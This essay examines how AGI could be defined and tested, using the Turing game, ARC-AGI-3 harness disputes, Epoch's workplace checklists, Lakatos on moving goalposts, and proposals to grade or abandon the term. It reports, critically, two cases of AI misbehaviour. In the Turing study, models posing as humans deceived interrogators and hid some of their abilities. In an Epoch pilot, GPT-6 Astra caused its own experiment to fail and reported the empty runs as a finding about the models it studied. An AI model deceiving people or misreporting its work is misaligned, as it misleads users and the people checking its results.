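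An invented example shows how much training for a test can weaken a pass as evidence of general intelligence. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new system is generally intelligent. She expects a generally intelligent system to pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time and any other system to pass 30 per cent of the time. If the system passes, she should raise her estimate from 20 per cent to 43 per cent. If developers start training for the test, so that systems without general intelligence pass 80 per cent of the time, a pass should raise her estimate only to 22 per cent, even though the questions and pass mark have not changed.

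### Turing's game in 2025

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of Turing's game with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary.) In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes chose which was the person. The results come from 1,023 games.

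Some models received only some background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, writes very short replies, never ends a sentence with a full stop and does not pretend to know much. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

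| Machine | Students took it for the human | Prolific participants took it for the human | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, as the 19-year-old | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, as the 19-year-old | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, short instruction | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short instruction | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short instruction | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators could not reliably pick out the person, and both models passed when playing the 19-year-old. Turing's own prediction, that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, was easier to fulfil. Against GPT-4.5 with the short instruction, they were right only 64 per cent of the time. Prolific participants who played against ELIZA, a program that nobody considers intelligent, identified the human 73 per cent of the time,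 just three points above Turing's figure.

Pennachin and Goertzel had thought that passing the Turing test would be sufficient for general intelligence, so on their view the result should have settled the matter, at least if five minutes is long enough. The transcripts help explain why it didn't. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often cited the style of the messages as the reason for their choices. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from deciding that a witness was human because it didn't know something that any AI would know, so a model had to hide some of what it could do in order to win.

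In 1950 it was reasonable to suppose that seeming intelligent would be harder for a machine than seeming human in other ways. Computers have since become very good at the logical and numerical work Turing had in mind, so interrogators look for something else. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game directly tests how humanlike a machine is, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to win it. They do not think GPT-4.5 won by superficial tricks, because it had to seem more human than a real person in each game. This reply is only partly convincing, since if interrogators judge mainly by style, a machine with the right style can beat a real person who writes stiffly.

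The result did show something narrower, that a model can stand in for a stranger in a short conversation without the other person noticing, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about fraud. The *Nature* commentary treated the result as evidence for only the lowest of its three tiers. Barnett's two-hour game on Metaculus, in which everyone knows how AI systems tend to fail, is a much harder test, and the five-minute result is little evidence of who would win it.

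### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said that Turing had "very smartly sidestepped" the question of what intelligence is by choosing a test. Brockman did not choose a test for AGI. He predicted that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". An opinion poll could check that prediction, but Turing thought polling was an absurd way to decide whether machines can think.

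At the launch on 3 September, Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Fried reports that he also suggested people might one day date AGI's creation to about this model. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes.

On 6 September, Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived", his third such announcement according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he had used a test suggested by the podcaster Lex Fridman, which was whether AI could build a company worth a billion dollars (Fortune, 2026). His September post did not mention this test, and nobody had yet shown that Astra could pass it. An analyst told Roytburg that the idea was still hypothetical. Marcus asked whether Huang had a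 financial motive, since Nvidia made the chips OpenAI used to train Astra.

The best evidence for the two men's claims came from the ARC Prize Foundation's games, in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment. In March the leading models had scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it remembers. The standard one is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories.

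The choice of harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. On its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, but with the adapter it scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent, which is still about eight times as high.

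It is not obvious which of Astra's scores is right. OpenAI had argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard harness concealed what Sol could do. This argument has some merit, because a person who plays one of the games remembers what she was just thinking, whereas a model in the standard harness is more like a player who forgets her reasoning after every move and has to consult her notes. But ARC Prize expects a real AGI to manage with the standard harness, and only a shared harness allows a direct comparison between companies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web says it uses documented features that any developer can call. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, each labelled with its harness.

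The comparison with people is more impressive than either percentage. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the people who finished, which is fairly demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledged that this had not happened.

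It nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the games, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Some critics had doubted the series itself before any model did well on the third version. "There's nothing about ARC that's general," the computer scientist Ben Recht said early in 2025, in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

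It can be fair to count a failure on ARC-AGI-3 against a model without accepting a pass as proof, as the tester in the earlier example shows. Before developers began training for her test, a pass raised her estimate of the probability of general intelligence from 20 per cent to 43, but a failure would have lowered it to 3. She could reasonably treat a failure as nearly conclusive and a pass as only encouraging, but she could not dismiss a pass as no evidence at all. Whatever estimate she starts with, if failing would make general intelligence less likely, passing must make it more likely. The foundation follows this rule when it calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization. Critics who cited the March scores as proof that models cannot learn should have become less confident after seeing the September scores.

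### What other tests of Astra found

Cronbach and Meehl expected two tests that measure the same quality to agree. By that standard, ARC-AGI-3 and the Intelligence Index, a set of general tests from the company Artificial Analysis, probably do not measure the same thing. The Next Web reports that the ARC-AGI-3 score rose eightfold from Sol to Astra while the index stayed at 61. Astra invented far fewer facts than Sol on one of the company's tests but was worse at handling long documents. One can describe this as uneven general intelligence or as a sign that neither score measures general intelligence, and the scores do not show which description is right.

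OpenAI's published scores also changed. According to The Next Web, a reporter who compared saved copies of the launch announcement found changes to five figures. Astra's rate of invented facts went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back, and a rival's score on a mathematics test fell by almost ten points and then recovered half of that. According to Fortune (2026), a disclaimer said that the figures were the maximum at any level of effort. Two researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, wondered about "benchmaxxing", which means repeating a test under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought the changes could be innocent, because developers are still adjusting both the model and the tests in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what they changed.

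Quoting the best of several attempts inflates a score more when the results vary more. If chance alone moves a result by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the best of six attempts will be about 2.5 points too high on average. The effect was small for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Its six reasoning settings averaged 98.3 per cent with the adapter, so quoting the best of them added less than 2 points, while the best scores in the two harnesses differ by 37. Old questions can inflate a score much more. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of finding and using flaws in software, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer questions may also have been harder.

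A week after the launch, the AGI Society checked Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, because neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test. It found no generally accepted test, and it found that nobody had tried Astra on some abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. Its evidence on Turing's game came from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger internal model, so although it shows what OpenAI can build, it isn't evidence of what Astra can discover.

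Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test in 2001. To pass, a machine must produce something that its designers cannot explain from its design. This was very hard when programmers wrote every rule their program followed. The makers of a language model can hardly explain in detail why it wrote one ordinary sentence and not another, so a machine today could come close to passing because its makers understand so little about how it works. A test can lose its validity even if nobody trains for it, because machines can change in kind.

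The economist Basil Halperin proposed to Roytburg a sign that no laboratory can train for. If investors expected AI to raise growth sharply, real interest rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each point of extra growth. Astra barely moved them. Long-term US government bond yields have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases. Interest rates are useful evidence about what investors expect but a weak test of intelligence, because investors could be wrong about Astra, or they could think that it is generally intelligent but that companies will take twenty years to make good use of it.

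### When it is legitimate to move the goalposts

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a way of defending a claim against every counterexample in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue first published in 1963 and 1964. A teacher and his pupils discuss a theorem about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. The number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces should equal 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a pupil suggests a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

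Another pupil, Delta, calls this a monster. He says a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra and the theorem still holds. Somebody then joins two triangular pyramids along one edge, which gives 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, and Delta changes the definition again. Lakatos called this monster-barring. Delta can keep changing the definition forever without anyone learning anything about polyhedra.

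The pupils do better when they go back to the proof. Its first step is to remove one face and stretch the rest flat, as if the solid were made of rubber. This is impossible with the hollow cube because the inner cube is not attached to the outer one. The pupils can therefore limit the theorem to solids for which this step works. They have changed the claim, as Delta did, but they can say which assumption was false and why.

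People who use a test of intelligence rely on an argument, usually an unstated one. Those who proposed chess assumed that playing it well requires the kind of thinking that people use for everything else. Deep Blue showed that this was false, so it was legitimate to drop chess as a test. It is also legitimate to drop Turing's game, since the transcripts show interrogators judging by style. Someone who says after each success that the machine is not really intelligent, but never says which assumption failed, is doing what Delta did.

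People who think well of the machines can explain away results too, by blaming every bad score on the harness. OpenAI's complaint in July was better because it identified two settings and tested the same model with them turned on, so other people could check whether they mattered.

gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, applies a later idea of Lakatos's to the ARC series. When the planet Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling it, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions in this way, and degenerating if they only explain away what has already gone wrong. The blogger considers ARC progressive because each version specifies new abilities to look for. This is mostly fair, though a list of abilities is not quite a prediction. The foundation's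 guess about efficiency was one, and it is to the foundation's credit that the guess could fail and that it said so when it did.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, accuses AI's critics of moving the goalposts. It says Marcus helped write a definition of AGI and then switched to his list of ten tasks. But Marcus and Brundage published the tasks in December 2024, ten months before Hendrycks and colleagues published that definition, so Marcus did not invent a harder test when he saw Astra. Still, he had more than one standard in print, which gives a critic some of the same freedom as inventing a new one.

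Forrester also published its criteria in August 2025, thirteen months in advance, and now says that Astra just meets them. They describe a first stage of AGI that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which is not very general. The early date is evidence that nobody adjusted the criteria to fit the result, but not that the criteria were sensible.

One way to check whether a test sets the bar too high is to ask whether typical people would pass it. Roytburg presents the ten tasks as a way to make the idea of a well-educated adult more concrete, but one of them is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. A machine that cannot write one may still be as intelligent as most people. This objection is strongest against someone who asks for "human-level" performance until machines reach it and then asks for genius.

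It also helps if people say when they would stop revising the test. In December 2024 Chollet offered such a rule, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Critics can change the test as often as they like under this rule, provided they keep finding such tasks. A stubborn critic could still go on searching for years after the last good example.

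ARC Prize may soon have to apply this rule to its own tests. For the next ones, it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds better AI. Both are worth measuring, but few of the 500 people who set the baseline for ARC-AGI-3 could design a better AI system. If most of them would fail the new test, a machine's failure would not show that it was less intelligent than they are.

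## Whether precision and openness to criticism conflict

Defenders of loose definitions fear that an exact one would make bad systems harder to criticize, while people who want a test fear that false announcements of general intelligence would be harder to challenge under a loose one. One can check how much exactness is to blame in either case by applying different definitions to a single system with a known record.

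### One system under four definitions

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, suits this purpose because its record is uneven. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it solved two open problems in theoretical physics. In the same month, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, thezvi reports in *AI #196*. Alpöge may have used a different version of Claude, so the proof may not be Fable's, but hardly any human could match even the physics.

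Fable's everyday work is less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested it and five other models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

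The percentages come from a checklist. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested slightly older models in October, explains that a score is the share of items a model meets on the list Epoch would use to assess an employee. At 100 per cent, Epoch could hand over the task. Any lower score is a fail, because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to answer that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing, then reported this as a key finding about those models.

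The table applies one definition of each kind to Fable.

| Definition | Does Fable qualify? | Someone who thinks Fable is a bad system | Someone who thinks the claim of AGI is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loose and broad:** "sufficient breadth and depth" of ability | Probably | Can call it an AGI with poor judgment | Can say its abilities are insufficient, but cannot prove it |
| **Loose and demanding:** can replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation | No | Can list its faults, but will hear that it isn't an AGI yet | Can win easily, because Fable is so far from the bar |
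| **Operational and broad:** does as well as an unskilled person at most cognitive tasks | Almost certainly | Can call it an AGI with poor judgment, and say which tasks it does badly | Could have won, but the results go against him |
| **Operational and demanding:** meets every item on Epoch's checklist | No | Can list the failed items, but will hear that it isn't an AGI yet | Can win by pointing to any failed item |

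Epoch's checklist is demanding and fairly exact, and it comes with real results. Epoch has not proposed it as a definition of AGI, however, and it would be an odd one, since it covers the work of a single research group.

### Exactness and the height of the bar

A critic who thinks Fable is a bad system can call it a bad AGI under either broad definition, but not under either demanding one. How exact the definition is doesn't affect this. Suppose AGI were defined as a certain average score on Epoch's tasks. With a pass mark of 60 per cent, both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would be AGIs. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, only Fable would be, and with 100 per cent, neither would. These definitions are equally exact, but a critic could call Astra a bad AGI only under the first.

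Exactness matters more to the person who disputes the claim, and mainly when a system is close to the threshold. Nobody needs a test to see that Fable cannot replace an army. But if someone replaced Epoch's checklist with the question of whether Fable is "as good as a competent researcher", its admirers could cite the physics, its detractors could cite the recycled ideas, and neither side would have to concede.

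A critic who relies on an exact condition can also lose the objection when a later system meets that condition. In 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen judged OpenAI's model o3 to be AGI. A commenter on a post by Milan on the Effective Altruism Forum called this absurd, arguing that human-level performance on ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3 was necessary for AGI, though not sufficient, and that o3 had not shown it. This was a good argument at the time, but it no longer works against GPT-6 Astra, given its results on ARC-AGI-3. The commenter had also named other tests, such as replacing a paralegal with no more than the usual supervision, but someone who had relied on ARC-AGI-3 alone would now have to concede or explain what was wrong with the test.

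A precise definition of AGI can make a system harder to criticize. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" but "very low wisdom". It solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted it to do. Under a loose definition, a critic can argue that Astra is not an AGI because understanding a request is part of general intelligence. She cannot argue this if everyone has agreed to define AGI by a set of mathematics problems and puzzles. She can still complain about Astra, but its makers can treat the complaint as a matter of taste.

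A better test might also measure how well models understand requests, as Epoch's tasks partly do. Hong and colleagues found that models did worse at open-ended tasks that call for judgment than at clearly defined ones such as coding. But people have to write and grade open-ended tests by hand, which costs far more than marking a mathematics problem. If testers choose only what is cheap to mark, an exact definition will tend to leave out the faults that users mind most. This problem comes from how people choose tests, and spending more money can reduce it.

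Precision and openness to criticism conflict much less than people on either side suppose. A low, exact threshold for AGI lets critics disprove false claims that a system meets it, and still call a system that does meet it a bad one. Complaints that pass the independence test, such as those about cost or fraud, do not depend on the threshold.

### A low bar with grades above it

One could therefore set a low bar for the category and then grade the systems that meet it, as *Levels of AGI* does. Mollick (2026) grades informally in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and judges Fable to be "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

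Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas. It chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and waterworks local governments were planning, and it produced the first issues by reading public agendas from 201 of these governments. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed this in. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business, partly because he worried that it would charge customers for a poor service.

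Mollick also asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its next was a children's game with bells. When it explained why a poem's rhythm mattered, it gave confident readings without considering what Auden had said about the poem. Fable could fix each problem within minutes of being told about it, but it did not notice any of them itself. Mollick was not always sure whether to blame the model or his own instructions.

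A reader learns much more from this than from "almost AGI". A teacher, for example, learns that she can trust Fable with the first draft of a course but should read the draft before her students do. Mollick wrote "almost" because his bar for AGI is fairly high. With a lower bar, he could have called Fable an AGI without changing any of his criticisms.

If the bar for general intelligence is low, every leading model soon clears it. The label then does not help anyone choose between models, and all the useful information is in the grades. The grades also need to be open to criticism. "Fable is expert at literary scholarship" could be false, and someone who doubts it needs to know which scholars to compare Fable with and who will do the marking. Grading therefore replaces one large argument about AGI with several smaller ones that are easier to settle.

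### A profile without a verdict

One can also report how a system does in each ability without saying whether it is an AGI. Epoch's figures for September's models show why this helps. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra came first on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Someone who wants to write programs would therefore choose Fable, despite its lower overall score.

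GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in every ability that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, but neither Astra nor Fable has such a clear lead over the other. Ranking them requires deciding how much mathematics matters compared with programming, which a profile leaves to the reader.

Profiles suit people who want to criticize a system, because a low score is itself a criticism. Nobody has made a claim of AGI for critics to dispute, but they can challenge the individual scores and ask what the profile leaves out. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index but are 17 points apart on its everyday work, so a buyer who saw only the benchmark scores would have missed that difference.

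An average also depends on which tasks testers keep. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The October leaders averaged 65 per cent over the remaining five categories. If Epoch had kept chart-making as a sixth category and a leader had scored 100 per cent on it, that leader's average would have been about 71 per cent. Dropping the task was sensible because Epoch wanted to know what models still could not do. But if testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average may hardly rise even as people hand over more of their work.

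The main limitation of profiles is that some people need a yes-or-no answer. A regulator who must license certain systems, for example, cannot decide which ones from a profile alone. She can turn the profile into a rule by setting a minimum level for each ability that worries her, such as finding flaws in software. That rule would be an operational definition, but it need not define AGI, and it would probably work better if it did not.

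### A procedure for judging claims

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes a way to judge claims of AGI when people cannot agree on a definition. It has roughly four steps:

1. Find the definition that the claim relies on, and say what it counts as an achievement. This might be good output, replacing workers, a place on a scale, a profile of human abilities, or efficient learning.
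2. Rate the definition low, partial or high on five criteria, and give a written reason for each rating. Do not add the ratings up.
3. Record separately who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who decides whether a system meets it, who can check or appeal, and who can change it.
4. Apply rival definitions to the same systems, and see which would support the claim.

Mollick's definition makes a convenient example. These ratings follow the published rules, though another reader might score it differently.

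| Criterion | What it asks | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Could competent judges agree on whether a system meets it? | Partial | A system could clearly fail, but there is no list of tasks |
| Generality | Does it require breadth that nobody can adjust afterwards? | Partial | It requires "most" tasks, but whoever applies it picks them |
| Autonomy | Does it say whether the system must act on its own initiative? | Low | It does not mention this |
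| Comparison | Does it say exactly whom the system must match? | Partial | It names human experts, but not which ones |
| Stability | Will it mean the same next year? | Low | Mollick adopted it for a single post |

The missing answer about autonomy makes a practical difference. Mollick himself says that Fable is probably not yet AGI if AGI means running a business independently. The third step would be to record that he chose the definition, set the tasks and gave the verdict. This is normal for a blog but would be a bad arrangement for a contract. Aguilera Briones stresses that somebody profiting from a definition does not make it false.

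He tries the procedure on an invented claim, meant to represent many real ones, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, a definition based on output could support the claim if everyone accepted the choice of tasks. A definition based on replacing workers gave no clear answer. *Levels of AGI* had placed the systems it examined at "Emerging", and the definitions based on human abilities and on efficient learning did not support the claim. The claim sounds stronger than it is because "well-educated adult" suggests a full range of abilities, while "many tasks" requires only some of them.

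This helps someone dispute a claim, because they can show that it is not yet definite enough to judge. The results can also change with the evidence, as they should. The answer based on efficient learning relied on the best entry in a 2025 competition, which solved 24 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. Anyone who repeated the exercise now would have to consider Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

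Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them himself, and he says that nobody has tested whether independent raters would agree with him. They may disagree about the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, for example. He rates it high for operationalizability because it draws on a century of psychological testing, but different graders may reach different totals when they apply it, so "partial" looks more accurate under his own rules.

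The procedure also assumes that definitions are meant to settle public claims. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that forecasters would weigh the criteria differently. So would people who want an early warning of danger, since they can tolerate false alarms, and people who only want a shared vocabulary, since they can tolerate vagueness. The procedure shows a government that the answer depends on which definition it adopts, but the government still has to choose one.

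He is most concerned about countries that import both AI and the definitions they use to regulate it. He wants them to be able to contest a definition, decide for themselves whether a system meets it, and refuse later changes. This seems reasonable even for a country that ends up using the same definition as everyone else.

### Giving up the word

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, would rather stop using the term "AGI". She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When researchers began using the term, every AI system was far outside the cloud, so people could understand the general direction they meant. Today's best systems are inside it, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others', so the term no longer indicates a particular direction.

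Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety, has compared the pursuit of AGI with driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving Chicago can go a very long way knowing only that she is headed for the Bay Area. Near the end she has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, and asking whether she is in the Bay Area yet does not help.

Differences between definitions of AGI matter more as AGI gets closer. Suppose, hypothetically, that the various definitions are met one after another between 2025 and 2045. In 2005, someone who said that AGI was "a few decades away" would have been about right under all of them. In 2026, a forecaster would have to choose between "it is here" and "it is nineteen years away", even though the definitions had not changed. Toner notes that this would matter less if AI had progressed smoothly, as from a preschooler to a graduate, because a system would then have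 met most of the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI became very good at some things while staying bad at others.

She thinks people use "AGI" mainly to say either that AI still has a long way to go or that everything will change at a certain point. She suggests that the first group say so plainly, or use "superintelligence", which is also fuzzy but still far enough away to point towards. She advises the second group to name the point and explain why it matters. Her examples include AI that does all AI research, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

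The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a more radical reason for dropping the word. She thinks general intelligence does not exist, and compares it with phlogiston and the aether in a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025). Eighteenth-century chemists wrongly thought that burning things gave off phlogiston, and nineteenth-century physicists wrongly thought that light travelled through the aether. Vallor thinks scientists can explain more by studying a range of separate capabilities. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, she urged them to help make the concept of general intelligence illegitimate in research and policy. She wants policy makers to ask which capabilities people and the planet need but do not yet have, instead of when AGI will arrive.

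The comparison with phlogiston works best against the view that general intelligence is a hidden quality that explains why people are good at many things. Phlogiston was supposed to explain burning, and chemists gave it up partly because metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if they are losing phlogiston. But many people use "AGI" to describe a machine that can do a great many tasks, not to explain its abilities. Such a machine could exist even if those abilities had nothing in common.

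4gravitons replies to Vallor by comparing AGI to a word processor. Everyone knows what a word processor is, even though processing words is not one natural ability and people still earn a living by writing. Word processors transformed the work of secretaries without doing all of it. An AGI might similarly be a product that covers enough intellectual tasks that employers stop hiring people to do them. This answers Vallor's claim that the concept has no meaning, but the concept is still inexact because someone has to say how many tasks are enough. OpenAI's charter had the same difficulty.

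Andrew Conner, whose correspondence Milan published, draws the opposite lesson from a similar example. He imagines people in the nineteenth century awaiting an "artificial general machine". Machines soon dug holes and bent metal far better than people and washed dishes about as well, but they still can hardly sew clothes. He thinks the question of when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks has no meaningful answer. But historians write about the industrial revolution without an answer, and a factory owner in 1850 did not need one to decide whether to buy a loom. They needed to know which tasks machines could do.

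### Specific goals instead of one general one

Dropping the word from conversation is easier than dropping it as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. Four of them concern definition:

- **Illusion of Consensus.** Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the paper, described this trap in Hendrix's interview. Privacy and fairness are contested too, and disagreement about them can be healthy, but only if people notice that they disagree.
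- **Supercharging Bad Science.** A vague goal produces claims that nobody can refute. Researchers can look at a result first and decide afterwards that it was a step towards AGI.
- **Presuming Value-Neutrality.** A definition that looks purely technical still favours some abilities over others. They give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example.
- **Generality Debt.** Builders rely on a system being "general" and put off deciding what it is for, much as programmers take shortcuts that somebody must fix later.

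They support the last point with eight possible meanings of "general" in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data, success on unfamiliar tasks, and performance that surprises people. A system could gain in one of these and lose in another, so an engineer who sets out to make it "more general" has not yet said what she will do. Such a system is also hard to test, because engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, and a product for every purpose has no particular conditions of use.

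They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more people help choose them. They also consider the objection that a better definition of AGI would avoid the traps. They grant that *Levels of AGI* avoids at least the first trap, and they cannot rule out other good attempts. But they think that people who adopt AGI as a goal usually want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word will encourage hype however carefully anyone defines it.

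The second reason is better. A laboratory could define AGI exactly and still pay other teams to work on crop diseases, but no definition can stop a reader from thinking of robots in films. Their own proposal, if the field must have a single goal, is "the support and benefit of human beings". People disagree about that at least as much as they do about intelligence, so it is open to the same criticism as AGI.

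### Whether milestones are any clearer

Concrete milestones would satisfy both kinds of critic, but many proposed milestones are not concrete. "AI that is as adaptable as humans" does not specify which humans or what they are adapting to, and definitions of AGI have the same problem. Toner also lists AI becoming conscious, which is harder to check than whether a system meets almost any definition of AGI.

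"Automated AI research" can also be vague, though it sounds more definite. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had wanted. In Epoch's test, the same model misread its own faulty experiment. An intern might make the same mistake, so Pachocki could be right, but it is hard to say what would show him to be wrong. A company that announces a vague milestone and judges for itself whether it has been reached is as free to claim success as one that announces AGI.

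Toner partly anticipates this. She quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who says that phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over and mean different things to different people. Toner therefore suggests vivid milestones for those who expect a radical transformation, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year, or space probes travelling to other stars at nearly the speed of light. Anybody could check these, but they would come long after most decisions about AI had been made. The milestones that would come early enough to guide a decision, such as automated research, are vaguer, and people who use them have to make them exact. METR's measure of the longest software tasks a model can complete is one of the few that are both early and exact, but it covers only software.

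There is also a case for keeping a common word, because people need a name for the subject to find one another's arguments about it. A voter who wants to ask a candidate about machines that could do most people's jobs cannot recite a list of milestones, and the candidate would probably address only the easiest ones. Toner accepts that many useful concepts are fuzzy, including love and justice, and even sees a use for "AGI-pilled", slang for expecting AI to become extremely powerful soon.

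A word can be clear enough to name a subject but too vague to settle questions about it, as Popper said of "sand dune". People discuss "poverty" without agreeing on a definition, while an official who pays benefits uses an income limit. The limit doesn't capture everything that poverty means, and critics can argue both that it is too low and that a particular family was wrongly refused. "AGI" could work the same way if people used it to name the subject and specified a test whenever money, law or a prediction depended on the answer. Announcements are harder to interpret, because an executive who says that AGI has arrived sounds as if he is reporting a result. Listeners can assume he is only raising the subject until he says what he measured.
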